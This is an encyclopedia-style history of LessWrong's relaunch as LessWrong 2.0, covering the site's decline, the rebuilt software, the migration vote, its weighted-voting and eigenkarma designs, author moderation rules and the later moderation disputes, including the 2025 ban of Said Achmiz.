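# The relaunch of LessWrong as LessWrong 2.0, 2017–2018

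## Why LessWrong declined and how it was replaced

LessWrong is a discussion site on human rationality and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI safety researcher, founded it in February 2009. According to LessWrong's history page, he had made less progress on AI safety than he wanted, and decided to teach the reasoning skills he thought the work required. He began on Overcoming Bias, a group blog he had been writing with the economist Robin Hanson since November 2006. His essays there, the Sequences, became the founding texts of the new site. Users wrote posts and comments and voted each other's contributions up or down, which gave each user a running score called karma. The people who gathered around the site and related blogs and meetups became the rationality community.

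The daily traffic counts in Issa Rice's *LessWrong analytics post* (2017) add up to 971,248 page views in April 2012, the busiest month, and 283,522 in June 2016, the quietest month after that. This 71% fall returned traffic to the range of the site's first year. Page views also overstate activity on the site, because search engines kept sending people to old pages. The most-viewed post, "Don't Get Offended", had a score of only 32, and a commenter on *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* pointed out that it ranked high on Google for its own title. Counts of contributors are probably a better guide. In late 2015 one user found only seven people who had earned more than 100 karma in the previous 30 days. *Data Analysis of LW* (2019), by an analyst on the team that rebuilt the site, shows most measures of activity peaking around 2011, holding steady or slipping slowly until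 2015, and then dropping steeply until 2017.

Matthew Graves, a long-standing user who writes as Vaniver, gathered the complaints in *LessWrong 2.0* (December 2015). He quoted one user who said that the owners were running the site in "pure maintenance mode" and had not changed how it worked in ages. Graves's own account of the decline was less gloomy. He compared LessWrong to a booster rocket, which lifts its payload and then drops away. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's research organisation, now had steady funding, so Yudkowsky could do research instead of writing essays to win support. People had also said most of what they had to say about rationality, and nobody was sure which new subjects belonged on the site.

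At that point Graves leaned heavily towards closing LessWrong to new posts and comments and keeping it as an archive. He worried that newcomers would follow a link to an old essay, find the site deserted, and conclude that this was what rationalists were like.

### The argument for a single conversation

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, made the case for revival in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* (November 2016). Her argument has six steps:

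1. The world is in a deadly puzzle, and needs extraordinarily good thinking to have decent odds of survival.
2. The rationality community and its neighbours, such as the effective altruism movement, have a real chance of helping. Salamon granted that this sounds like hubris, but thought that their track record partly supported it.
3. To help, these people have to think together in a way that accumulates. Their subjects must include technical AI safety, the wider state of the world, and methods of thinking.
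4. Accumulation is easier within a single conversation, where people reply to one another, share vocabulary, build on arguments they have already accepted, and have to answer when someone points out an error.
5. Such a conversation works better if there is one set of posts that everyone can assume everyone else has read.
6. LessWrong used to provide this and nothing does now. Good writing continues, but it is scattered, so a writer can ignore contrary evidence without anyone calling it out.

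Salamon concluded that the community should rebuild a common meeting place, at LessWrong or somewhere else. The first two steps of her argument explain why this was urgent, but a reader can reject both and still accept the rest. The argument depends mostly on steps 4 and 5, for which she gave plausible reasons but no evidence. She also left open whether anyone could rebuild such a place once its writers had gone, and most of the criticism was about that question.

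A user called Alexandros replied that "strong writers enjoy their independence". Hanson had never moved to LessWrong. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote some of the site's most popular posts as Yvain, had started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2013, and by 2016 it was far larger than LessWrong. Alexandros wanted a page of links to other people's sites, modeled on the technology forum Hacker News. Another commenter warned that copying whole posts to LessWrong would lead search engines to rank the copies above the originals and leave readers with no reason to visit small blogs.

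This objection weakens the hope that everyone would write in one place, but it does less damage to Salamon's premises, which mainly depend on people reading and replying in one place. Even a commenter who thought a network of independent blogs would be healthier than a central forum conceded in 2017 that the bloggers would not form a network without a central place to find them. The rebuilding team chose roughly this compromise between independent blogs and a central forum. In *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* (June 2017), Oliver Habryka, the team's main programmer, described a tool that would automatically copy a trusted blogger's new posts to LessWrong, as a link or in full, and promised authors some power over the comments on their posts.

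### Whether software was the problem

Alexander doubted that a revival would work. In a 2017 Reddit comment, he gave eight reasons for the decline, most of which had little to do with the website. In his view, Yudkowsky had made decision theory, metaphysics and self-help feel like parts of one philosophy, but when other people wrote about the same subjects, the site felt like a random bulletin board. Yudkowsky could also write about fields that attract crackpots without being boring or sounding like a crackpot, which few others managed. Some posts read like parodies of the community. The audience was an awkward mix of engineers with physics doctorates and clever, lonely teenagers. The site had a norm against politics, but nobody had spelled it out or enforced it well.

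Alexander's last two reasons concerned the site itself. People were too nervous to post in the section for serious work, so nearly everything went into the casual one. LessWrong then got a reputation as a bad place to post. Respected writers stayed away, but newcomers who didn't know about the reputation kept posting, and their posts confirmed it. Alexander feared that revival projects would address only this last problem and not the earlier causes.

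Habryka argued in September 2017 that people should ask why LessWrong would have succeeded, rather than why it declined. He said that any online platform decays unless someone keeps repairing it, and that nobody at LessWrong had the motivation, the mandate and the resources to do so. Everyone could see the faults but assumed that somebody else was about to fix them. Habryka said he had put off working on LessWrong for months himself because he vaguely expected Arbital, another planned platform for explanation and debate, to solve the same problems, though Arbital had never really promised to.

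He compared newcomers who wrote embarrassing posts to undergraduates, who say naive things about their field for years before they contribute to it. The top commenters he interviewed had typically taken three to six months to feel comfortable commenting often, and six to eight months to start posting often. He proposed letting people write weak essays without making everyone else read them.

The lack of a mandate explains well why known faults lasted for years. It is a weaker answer to Alexander's first point, since authority and money can't produce another writer who can make unrelated subjects cohere. Habryka answered that point by listing Salamon, Alexander, Carl Shulman, Sarah Constantin and others as writers who could cover the same ground without sounding like cranks.

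*LessWrong Is Not about Forum Software, LessWrong Is about Posts* (July 2017) argued that the way to revive the site was to get Yudkowsky back from Facebook, then get Alexander back, then keep the essayist Gwern, who had never left. Everyone else would more or less follow. A member of the rebuilding team replied that Yudkowsky preferred Facebook partly because he could moderate there more easily and with less pushback, an advantage that depended on the software. Another commenter saw no reason for Yudkowsky or Alexander to return to a site with a shrinking readership when both had livelier audiences elsewhere.

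So tools and writers are hard to separate as causes, and the team pursued both. At the team's request, Yudkowsky began publishing his book *Inadequate Equilibria* on the new site on 28 October 2017, about five weeks after the site opened to the public. Activity began to rise around that time, but the opening and the book's publication were too close together to tell which contributed more.

### One user against the moderation tools

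The best evidence for Habryka's explanation is the case of the user Eugine_Nier. In June 2014 Trike Apps, the software company that hosted and maintained the old site, looked into a complaint from the user Jiro and found that Nier had downvoted more than half of Jiro's comments. Nier was also by far the heaviest downvoter of several other people. He admitted the downvoting to Kaj Sotala, a moderator, and said he was weeding out users who weren't rational enough. Some of his targets had posted less or found the site unpleasant to visit.

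Sotala became a moderator when someone gave moderation powers to the ten users with the most karma so that they could delete spam. He asked the community what to do, and took the replies as permission to use his own judgement. On 3 July he banned Nier permanently. He cited a harassment clause in the site's content deletion policy, which did not mention downvoting, and argued that harassment by downvoting was still harassment. The ban stopped Nier from posting but not from voting, and Trike did not fix this until 24 July.

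Nier apparently returned as Azathoth123 in December 2014, according to *Timeline of the rationality community*, which Rice began. Moderators later banned VoiceOfRa and The_Lion as further accounts of his. These were sockpuppets, extra accounts that let one person post or vote as if they were several people. They exploited the karma rules, which required karma to downvote but not to upvote. Silent accounts could therefore upvote an active one until it had enough karma to downvote people in bulk.

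Moderators could do little more than remove comments and ban accounts. They could not reverse a banned account's votes or spot accounts that voted but never commented. One person with moderating experience estimated that Nier could create a replacement account in about ten seconds. On 1 December 2016, Graves turned off downvoting for everyone as a temporary measure.

Commenters disagreed about how much this mattered. One thought that Nier had probably driven off promising new writers. Another called him the sort of troll that every open forum gets, and thought the real failure was that LessWrong couldn't deal with him. If the second commenter is right, the affair was more a symptom of LessWrong's decline than a cause of it, which fits Habryka's account well.

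### New code

Better tools would have helped, but hardly anyone could build them. The old site ran on a copy of Reddit's code from about 2009, which was hard to change. Habryka blamed its age, its complexity and its monolithic design, in which the parts depend on one another so closely that a programmer can't safely change one alone. Other programmers who had looked at the code described stored copies of calculated values everywhere and almost no comments to explain them. One of them, fluent in Python, tried to add a page where administrators could see who had voted on a comment. After studying the code for four to six hours, this volunteer guessed that the job would take another 10 to 15, and gave up. Testing was slow too, because the site took about 15 minutes to register karma given to a test account.

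The need for approval made the old site even harder to change. By Habryka's account, adding link posts to it would have meant three weeks of getting approval from various parties and hiring a contractor who first had to learn the code. Adding them on the new code took an afternoon.

The team therefore started again, with tools that many web programmers already knew:

- React builds a page out of reusable components in the reader's browser.
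- GraphQL is a language in which a program asks the server for exactly the data it needs.
- Meteor is a framework for writing both the server and the browser side in JavaScript.
- Vulcan.js sits on top of Meteor and supplies ready-made parts for sites of this kind.

Other programs could request the site's data through a programming interface, so outsiders could build their own front ends. The first important one was GreaterWrong, which showed the same posts and comments in a plainer design. Users who disliked the new site's comment editor went there. The editor tried to convert formatting marks as people typed, and it would read the underscores in a pasted web address as italics and break the link. In March 2018, a team member argued that the main site still had to be good in its own right, since it had 30 times GreaterWrong's traffic, but counted the programming interface as a strong reason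 to adopt the new code. The code was later named ForumMagnum, and by 2023, when *How ForumMagnum builds communities of inquiry* appeared, it also ran the Effective Altruism Forum.

Habryka did most of the programming and had been working on the site for about four months by September 2017. Ben Pace ran the project with him. Graves, who worked at MIRI, helped support and oversee it part-time. In the discussion of her 2016 post, Salamon had proposed Graves as the site's "benevolent dictator for life", a half-joking title from open-source software for a leader with the final say. Raymond Arnold worked part-time on the website, Eric Rogstad helped set up its architecture, and Harmanas Chopra helped build the karma system and interview users.

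The project's first funding was an $80,000 grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism and $10,000 from Rogstad, and CFAR gave the project a legal home. The team was attempting to replace the old code completely with this $90,000. In the 2016 discussion, one commenter had estimated that just fixing the code would cost $100,000 or more.

The new site began as a closed test at lesserwrong.com. In *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (September 2017), Graves announced that anyone could register from 20 September. The team had already imported posts, comments and accounts from the old database. Passwords could not be transferred, because the old site stored them only in scrambled form and the new one scrambled them differently. The import also lost a few things, including old polls and their results. The team kept copies of the original database, redirected old web addresses to the new pages, and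 watched the old site's traffic records for links it had missed.

### The vote

Graves had also promised that veteran users would decide whether the new site took over lesswrong.com. Voting opened in March 2018 to everyone who had at least 1,000 karma in September 2017. In *Leaving beta* (March 2018), he wrote that the community should be able to look at the result and say "no thanks", and that the move would not happen if more than half of the votes were against it.

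The choice was between migrating and turning the old site into a static archive. Graves gave two reasons for not offering the option of leaving it as it was. First, old regulars had agreed that the site felt abandoned, and it was putting newcomers off. Second, Trike was struggling to apply security patches to the old server and code, and no longer wanted to be responsible for them.

The form also lacked a "migrate later" option, which some people wanted. One voter left both boxes blank and asked the team to repair the comment editor first. A meetup organiser in San Francisco, whose group got more newcomers from lesswrong.com than from anywhere else, wanted working meetup pages before any move. Team members' replies come close to explaining the omission. They had aimed to match the old site's core features, move as soon as possible after that, and keep improving the site at its permanent address.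 The form had a space for comments, and they said that if many people made their yes conditional on the same repair, they would make it before moving.

| | Number | Share of the 376 eligible users |
|---|---|---|
| Migrate | 102 | 27% |
| Archive | 15 | 4% |
| Total for the two options | 117 | 31% |

Of the votes for one option or the other, 87% were for migrating. The eligible voters were demanding, since they had put the most into the old site, but more than two thirds of them chose neither option. Many had presumably left years before, and their silence could mean indifference as easily as assent. Some who voted to migrate may also have disliked the alternative rather than liked the new design. One voter chose migration because people wouldn't be able to edit their old posts in an archive. The result suggests that few veterans objected strongly enough to prefer closing the site, but it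 is weaker evidence that most of them wanted what the team had built.

It was enough under the rule Graves had set. The team scheduled the switch for the evening of 22 March 2018. At 6pm Pacific time Trike would take a last snapshot of the old database and hand it over, and at 7pm lesswrong.com would start pointing to the new servers, while the import of the newest posts and comments ran in the background.

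## Vote weight and the choice of what readers see

Habryka wanted newcomers to be able to publish weak essays without making everyone else read them. The old site had tried to separate serious posts from casual ones with two sections. Main was for careful posts that their authors wanted to show off, and Discussion was for everything else. Authors had to choose a section before anyone else had read the post, so their choice probably reflected their confidence more than the post's quality. As Alexander had noted, most people were too nervous to use Main. Some who did use it didn't know the site's norms, and the site then showed their posts to everyone. Moderators had also stopped promoting good posts from Discussion to Main, and Discussion listed the newest posts first regardless of score, so readers had no easy way to find only the best recent writing.

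On LessWrong 2.0, people published posts, and votes and moderators then determined how many readers saw them. It therefore mattered a great deal whose votes counted.

### The logarithmic rule

Vote weight is the number of points that one user's vote adds or removes. Habryka thought that people who regularly produce insights are better at spotting them in other people's work, so their votes should move scores further. His first rule, in September 2017, was a simple one:

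vote weight = log₅(voter's karma)

A user with 25 karma has a vote weight of 2, because 5² = 25. The weight is 4 at 625 karma and 5 at 3,125. Each additional point of weight requires five times as much karma, so a user with 3,125 karma has 125 times the karma of a user with 25 but only 2.5 times the vote weight.

The formula, applied literally, would give new users almost no vote weight, so the beta site gave them one point to start with. One user wanted to remove that point so that nobody with less than 5 karma could affect a score. This would have slowed down anyone creating sockpuppets, and one good comment earns roughly 5 karma. A team member replied that new users would vote, see nothing happen, and assume the site was broken.

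The same user worried that weighted votes would inflate scores. On the old site, a score of 7 meant that seven more people had voted up than down, but with weighted votes it could come from two people. The team later let readers hover over a score to see how many people had voted, though not how many had voted each way. Some users had said that seeing their downvotes made them defensive.

### Eigenkarma

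*Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* proposed a more ambitious scheme, "Eigenkarma", as a defence against trolls such as Nier. Under the logarithmic rule, anyone's upvote adds to a user's karma, and upvotes differ only in vote weight. Eigenkarma would give a user's votes more weight if trusted users had upvoted that user. Those trusted users would have gained their trust in the same way, through upvotes from other trusted users.

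The definition is circular, but Google's PageRank had already solved the same problem for web pages. PageRank treats a link as a vote for the page it leads to, and gives the vote more weight if the linking page scores highly. The scores that satisfy this rule for every page at once form an eigenvector, which gives eigenkarma its name. Habryka took the idea from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "eigendemocracy".

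A commenter advised the team to start the trust from a few named accounts. The reason shows up in a site with just four accounts. Alice and Bob upvote only each other, and so do two sockpuppets. The site hands out half of all trust as starting shares. The other half flows along upvotes, with each account dividing what it passes on equally among the accounts it has upvoted. The final shares are:

| | Alice | Bob | The two sockpuppets together |
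|---|---|---|---|
| All four accounts start equal | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| All trust starts from Alice | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| All trust starts from Alice, and Bob also upvotes one sockpuppet | 57% | 29% | 14% |

If everyone starts with equal trust, the two sockpuppets hold half the trust on the site even though nobody else has upvoted them. They gain nothing by upvoting each other if trust starts from Alice. The weak point, shown in the last row, is that one careless upvote from Bob gives them both trust.

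The main objection to eigenkarma in 2017 was that people could game it by colluding. One user said it would fail because PageRank can be gamed this way and communities are excellent at collusion, and thought it more important to make toxic people leave. Another replied that PageRank had made Google far better than its competitors, and that Google kept adjusting it as people attacked it. LessWrong had fewer resources than Google, but it also had fewer attackers, and they had less to gain. Habryka added that collusion had not been a problem on the old site apart from one troll, Nier, and he blamed that case on poor moderation tools. This seems right for a small forum, but it also weakens the case for eigenkarma, because better tools might be enough if one troll was the whole problem.

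Another objection to both systems is that they treat upvotes on someone's writing as evidence about that person's votes, although writing well and judging well are different skills. *EigenKarma*, a February 2023 proposal from a volunteer project to give each user a personal network of trusted people, drew the same objection. One commenter did not want upvotes on someone's mathematics articles to count as indirect support for Buddhism. *Improving on the Karma System* (2021) suggested avoiding the problem by having users rate posts out of five stars and gain voting weight when their ratings matched a moderator's later review. Critics said that people give five stars to almost everything, and that the mathematics was much harder to follow than addition.

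Karma also rewards people for posting a lot. A commenter on *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* proposed a correction:

K = (U − 3D) × P^0.3 / R

Here U and D are a user's weighted upvotes and downvotes, P is the number of posts and comments, and R is how many times people have read them. Someone who writes eight times as much at the same quality would score only about 1.9 times as high. Another user replied that dividing by reads would penalize popular posts, since people are less likely to upvote something that already has a high score. A third user thought rewarding quantity was useful because it makes sockpuppets harder to build up and bans harder to recover from. Habryka was sympathetic to this kind of correction, but vote weight still depends on total karma.

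LessWrong appears never to have used eigenkarma. Habryka was experimenting with it in September 2017, and in 2018 the team still wanted a voting system that could move toward it. By 2019 he was listing its drawbacks, which *Improving on the Karma System* quotes. Giving new users no voting power would take away an easy way to join in. The site would need separate numbers for the points on a user's posts, their total karma and their trust. Scores would also change for reasons nobody could see, which would make them less rewarding. In the example above, Alice falls from 67% to 57% although no votes on her writing have changed. Habryka still thought eigenkarma would probably filter posts better. In 2023, a reader of *EigenKarma* opened a prediction market on whether LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum would start using that project's system by 2025, which suggests that LessWrong didn't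 already have something like it.

### Strong votes

The team changed the logarithmic rule in 2018 by adding a second kind of vote. People had been using upvotes both to encourage a helpful remark in a conversation and to mark something as important enough to read years later. Now one click gave a normal vote, and holding the button down gave a strong one. In the trial version, normal votes were worth 1 to 3 points and strong votes 1 to 15, depending on the voter's karma.

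At first the site automatically gave an author's strong vote to everything the author wrote. One user complained that a comment's score mostly showed who had written it, since most comments get few votes. *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018) announced that comments would start with a normal vote, while posts kept the strong one.

Users could cast strong votes on everything, and the team relied on good faith and the small nuisance of holding down a button to discourage this. Critics said this gave extra influence to whoever ignored the unwritten limit. The team planned to make a person's strong votes weaker the more they used them, but refused to punish anyone for voting too strongly because it believed people should not have to justify their votes. Several users whose strong votes carried a lot of weight later said they rarely used them on comments, because 10 points felt like far too much.

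The team reduced the top normal vote to 2 points in February 2020. A table by jimrandomh and others gives the weights as they stood in April 2025, and the figures below set them beside the original rule:

| Voter's karma | September 2017 rule | Normal vote, 2025 | Strong vote, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 625 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 3,125 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 25,000 | 6.3 | 2 | 10 |
| 500,000 | 8.2 | 2 | 16 |

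So normal votes are now more equal than they were in 2017, and the large differences come from strong votes.

People still disagree about whether weighted voting entrenches insiders, and much of the argument has taken place on the Effective Altruism Forum, which runs on the same code. *revisiting the karma system* argued that heavy votes let a small group decide which threads people see, which encourages groupthink. The standard reply is that a logarithmic scale keeps the differences in vote weight small. The post questioned this because its author had reached a 5-point strong vote with fewer than a dozen top-level posts.

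Habryka has defended vote weighting as one of his most useful changes to LessWrong. He said that when a post becomes popular on Reddit, it draws in many outsiders, whose votes outnumber those of the regulars. This is a good argument for giving newcomers less weight than regulars, but a weaker one for giving one regular's vote 16 points and another's 5.

### From personal blog to frontpage

Under the September 2017 plan, a newcomer's post would first appear on their personal blog, their own page on the site. Subscribers to the author would also see it, unless they had set a minimum score that it hadn't reached. If the post was good, a moderator or a high-karma user would promote it to the frontpage, the list that every visitor saw by default. Authors with enough karma could promote their own posts. Any author could refuse to let moderators promote a post.

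The essay then competes with everything else on the frontpage. Habryka based the ranking on the one used by Hacker News, which combines a post's points with its age. A commonly cited version of that formula is:

rank score = (p − 1) / (t + 2)^1.8

where p is the number of points and t is the age in hours. If the essay is three hours old and has 21 points, it scores 20 / 5^1.8, or about 1.10. A day-old post with 101 points scores 100 / 26^1.8, or about 0.28, and drops below it. The older post would need about 390 points to keep level. Habryka's plan did not specify the constants, and a smaller exponent would keep old posts near the top for longer.

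Established authors have an advantage here. With the 2025 weights, a post by someone with 25,000 karma starts at 10 points, while the newcomer's essay starts at 1.

Any ranking that favours new posts will eventually bury good ones. Habryka thought people on Facebook forgot their best ideas, and he wanted LessWrong to build on its own. The last step was therefore a short list of featured posts, later called curated posts. Moderators would choose about three a week that they thought the whole community should know, and readers could subscribe to just these by email or feed.

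The biggest departure from the plan was in who promoted posts. Habryka had wanted to give this power to many more people than had been able to promote posts to Main. In practice, moderators chose suitable posts and moved them to the frontpage if the author allowed it. This gives more consistent results, but the site again depends on a few people to do the work, as the old one did. Someone who dislikes the moderators' taste can still publish on a personal blog, though far fewer people will see the post.

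*Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* said that a post was probably wrong for LessWrong if its author mainly wanted to rally people to action rather than explain something. An essay on how a voting system works would pass this test, but an appeal to vote for a particular candidate would not. The team later applied the test only to the frontpage, so authors could still publish such appeals on their personal blogs.

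The June plan also strongly discouraged highly political subjects, on the grounds that they are a bad place to learn how to reason. It left open the possibility of a separate area, hidden from newcomers, where votes would add less to a user's karma. When users discussed this in September, a moderator of the Slate Star Codex forum on Reddit asked for a complete ban on "culture war" arguments. That forum confined them to a weekly thread, which drew several thousand comments and still affected the tone everywhere else. The blogger Ozymandias, who had asked for a way to keep such arguments out of the comments on particular posts, thought a complete ban might go too far because it could rule out discussing sexism in the rationality community, or whether effective altruists should support controversial causes.

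Graves preferred a general but flexible norm against politics. People could write about it on their own pages, but moderators would almost never promote it. This became the usual practice, and it was probably the team's best use of personal blogs, since moderators could keep politics off the frontpage without deleting anything.

### Votes deep in a thread

Comments don't go through this process. Their ranking depends mostly on readers' votes, which may be very few. Habryka described the result in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), his explanation for banning one of the site's most active critics.

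In his account, Achmiz would post a question or criticism directly under a post, and it would usually get upvotes. Fewer people voted on each successive reply. About three levels down, nearly all the votes came from moderators and a handful of very active users who took a strong interest in Achmiz's comments. If the moderators didn't vote, the scores on Achmiz's replies rose and those on the author's fell. If they did, scores swung wildly, because everyone voting had heavy votes. The author, who couldn't see who was voting, could easily mistake the score for the opinion of the whole site.

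If five newer users each give the author's reply a normal upvote and one user with 25,000 karma gives it a strong downvote, the reply loses 5 points overall, because the upvotes add 5 and the downvote removes 10. On a popular post with a hundred voters, the same strong vote would have little effect on the score.

Habryka was not sure this was what had happened. He was inferring the pattern from scores, because votes are anonymous even to administrators except when they investigate serious abuse. He was also a party to the dispute. But users of the Effective Altruism Forum have noticed something similar. In a poll there, *Vote power should scale with karma*, one person said that a couple of heavy downvotes could quickly sink a reasonable comment deep in a thread about animal welfare. Another replied that weighted votes helped keep moderation sustainable, and that they mostly agreed with the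 community when it voted a post below zero.

Equal votes would only partly fix this. If only the same four people are still voting, they decide the score whether their votes are worth 1 point or 10. Equal votes would let a few passing readers outvote them more easily, but would also make sockpuppets more powerful. Habryka said he didn't really know what to do. He mentioned limiting how often a person can vote, and noted that a sitewide ban takes away a user's votes along with the right to comment.

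## Who may moderate a discussion

Votes affect how prominent a comment is. On LessWrong 2.0, the site's staff, a group of trusted users, or the post's author could also decide whether a comment stays on the page and whether its writer may post another.

Staff have always had final authority over moderation. Habryka has described the usual arrangement as a "unilateral dictatorship" under a head administrator. The team also planned a group of trusted users called the Sunshine Regiment. Sotala and nine other high-karma users had a similar role on the old site. In February 2018, one commenter still assumed that the Regiment would tag posts for the frontpage and mark what to highlight or hide. But the rules that the team published that month gave it no role, and staff made the major decisions in the disputes that followed. The Regiment seems never to have become an independent moderating body,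 and the team gave authors much more power.

### The rules of February 2018

Habryka announced the rules on 18 February 2018 in *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*. Authors with 100 karma could moderate the posts on their personal blogs. Authors with 2,000 karma could also moderate their frontpage and curated posts. They first had to declare one of three styles:

- **Easy Going:** the author deletes only obvious spam and trolling.
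- **Norm Enforcing:** the author tries to enforce particular rules.
- **Reign of Terror:** the author deletes anything they judge annoying or counterproductive.

Authors could also write their own guidelines, which readers saw above the comments and again when writing one. They could then:

- delete a comment, with the option of a public notice and a reason;
- delete a comment and all the replies to it without trace, with the option of sending the commenter a private reason;
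- ban a user from commenting on that post;
- ban a user from commenting on any of their posts.

When a comment was deleted, the site automatically sent its text to its writer. At first, an author's declared moderation style was only a label, so an author who chose Easy Going could delete comments without a trace as freely as one who chose Reign of Terror.

Habryka expected to raise the 2,000 threshold after importing votes from the old site. It was still 2,000 in May 2026, and the threshold for personal blogs had fallen to 50, according to Zack M. Davis's *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026).

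### The case for author moderation

The team argued that good writers leave if they can't control their comment sections. Moderators also wanted to promote these writers' best posts to the frontpage, and authors might see promotion as a punishment if they lost control of the comments as a result. But the team also thought the frontpage should reflect the whole community and not just the people who write posts, so it chose the higher karma threshold as a compromise.

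A week later Raymond Arnold published the fullest defence of the policy, as Raemon (2018), in *Meta-tations on Moderation*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Much of the community's progress over the previous five years had happened on Facebook, on scattered blogs, in private documents and in person, where other people couldn't easily find it or build on it.
2. Writers prefer these places partly because the discussion is better. Arnold said that if he weren't working on LessWrong, he would rather discuss a new idea in a Facebook thread. His friends there tried to repair a weak idea, while LessWrong commenters tore holes in parts that it didn't depend on.
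3. If authors can't have the discussion they want on LessWrong, they will have it in private or not at all. Critics won't be able to comment there either.
4. No single set of rules suits everyone. It is better to let authors set different rules and keep every discussion public.
5. A critic who can't comment on a post can still write another post in reply.

Arnold called this arrangement a "Public Archipelago". He adapted it from Scott Alexander's thought experiment in which groups that can't agree on laws move to separate islands. On LessWrong, one author might require commenters to take certain ideas as given, and another might require graduate-level mathematics. If an author deleted everyone who disagreed even slightly, the staff would talk to the author and might take away the author's moderation powers.

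The third step is convincing for writers who have a good private alternative. But the argument also depends on criticism being less scarce than new ideas. Arnold believed it was, so he thought punishing people for ideas was worse than punishing them for criticism. His evidence was mostly his own experience and what writers had told the team.

Said Achmiz had the opposite impression of Facebook. He said the rationalist discussions he had read there were poor, and a few had lowered his opinion of prominent people. He also argued that writers get worse without criticism, and gave the decline in Yudkowsky's writing over ten years as an example. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had used his best ideas first, which seems at least as likely.

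There was also a practical objection that people might have to learn a separate set of rules for each author on LessWrong, rather than one for each forum as on Reddit.

### Deletion without trace

Achmiz's main objection to the February rules was that authors could remove comments and ban people without anyone else finding out. He asked for at least a public log of all moderation actions. Slate Star Codex already had a public register of bans, even though Alexander openly ran it as a Reign of Terror. Achmiz thought this openness contributed to the blog's good atmosphere.

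Habryka hadn't considered a moderation log but liked the idea. Arnold promised one, but defended the ability to hide deleted comments. Nier had left more than 100 comments on one of Ozymandias's posts, and readers didn't want to scroll past a hundred deletion notices. Some comments were so hateful that even a reminder of them hurt the author. Explaining each deletion also took work and invited arguments.

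The team did build the log, which lists deleted comments and the users whom authors have banned, so readers can now trace deletions. They still have to look for the log, however, and a comment section gives no sign that a critic is missing. Commenters had pointed out this weakness in 2018 and suggested a flag on each affected post. At one point the log showed only ten deleted comments, because the team had accidentally removed the buttons for loading more.

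Another commenter said there was no point debating the merits, because the team had made the rules to suit Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had made these powers a condition of taking part, and the karma thresholds included him while excluding most other frontpage authors.

Habryka admitted part of this, saying that Yudkowsky's unwillingness to cross-post without the power to delete was "definitely a big consideration". But even before discussing the new site with Yudkowsky, he had wanted authors to moderate their personal blogs, and Yudkowsky hadn't asked for control of frontpage posts. Yudkowsky did request traceless deletion. Habryka had also considered it for spam, but said the team probably wouldn't have built it in that form without Yudkowsky's request. Arnold confirmed that the team had prioritized it to get Yudkowsky posting again quickly, and said other authors had asked for it too.

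The charge is largely right about traceless deletion and weaker about the rest. One commenter suggested making Yudkowsky a moderator instead of giving moderation powers to every high-karma author. Arnold conceded that the suggestion wasn't obviously wrong, but expected little abuse and thought any damage would be easy to undo.

### Authors judging their own critics

The argument resumed in mid-2025, after an author banned Achmiz from commenting on his posts. Wei Dai, a long-standing user, returned to the 2018 announcement and argued that letting authors ban commenters demands too much of people's rationality. He argued that authors have to judge their critics when their own judgment is most likely to be biased, and that they can silence the most effective critics. Dai didn't trust himself with this power and had more or less committed never to use it except against obvious spam.

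A moderator replied that a ban doesn't silence critics, because they can write their own posts, where criticism is more likely to improve the discussion. But fewer people may see a separate post, and some critics won't write one. In 2018, a commenter had called a critical summary of a research paper the most valuable thing they had ever read about meditation. The summary was a comment by someone who had never published a post. If the original post's author had asked for no criticism of meditation, it might not exist. Someone answered that this author would almost certainly not have deleted it. But the fear of deletion can discourage people even if authors rarely delete anything.

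Ben Pace, unlike his fellow moderator, worried that bans suppress criticism, but he still thought authors needed the power to ban. He believed one occasional commenter had stolen money from another, and he thought the victim shouldn't have to plead with a moderator to keep that person out of their comments. Pace suggested showing critical posts above the comments on the post they criticized, which would give banned critics more prominence than they had before.

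Achmiz preferred an ignore button like GreaterWrong's, which collapses a person's comments for the reader who uses it and leaves them visible to everyone else. Pace thought this would be like a group conversation in which one person pretends not to hear another. The reply was that LessWrong's comments already branch into separate conversations, and an author can skip any of them.

An ignore button would save the author from reading the comments, but other readers could still notice an unanswered question and think less of the author. How much that matters was a central issue in Achmiz's own case.

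### The ban of Said Achmiz

In August 2025 Habryka banned Achmiz for three years. Achmiz had built a website for reading the Sequences and worked on GreaterWrong, and Habryka said these contributions had greatly raised the threshold for banning him.

*Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* describes a recurring pattern in which Achmiz would ask a question that seemed to imply the author had done something wrong, then dismiss the author's long answer as inadequate. If someone asked what standard he was applying, he would deny that he was judging anyone. Habryka guessed that a good reply takes about five times as long to write as a critical comment. The critic can leave at any point, but an author who stops replying looks evasive.

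Achmiz had written in 2020 that if an author doesn't answer simple requests for definitions or examples, readers should assume the author is ignorant. Habryka said that the site had never accepted this rule, but that new authors had no way of knowing this.

Moderators had tried milder measures, starting with a warning in about 2017. In 2023, while the team was already revising its moderation policy, Achmiz got into a long conflict with Duncan Sabien, who had written a set of proposed discussion norms for the site. Arnold limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. He also questioned Sabien's use of author bans, since Sabien had blocked Davis from commenting while proposing norms that would affect everyone. Arnold leaned towards requiring authors to let everyone comment on posts proposing such norms.

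Author bans might have made a sitewide ban unnecessary, and the staff had encouraged authors to use them. According to Habryka, Achmiz responded by claiming that authors who used them must be acting in bad faith and deserved social punishment. Achmiz behaved better for a few months after the 2023 limit, then did it again. If this account is accurate, he was penalizing authors for using a tool meant to protect them from him.

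Habryka estimated that he had spent around 100 hours on Achmiz in almost every year since the relaunch. He also guessed that Achmiz would rank about 20th if users named the people who had shaped the site's culture.

He considered having a panel of impartial judges decide, but thought good judges would be hard to recruit and committees rarely work hard. He wanted one person to be responsible. Users who object can complain or leave. They can also try to persuade Yudkowsky to appoint another head moderator, or ask the board of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, to replace Habryka as chief executive.

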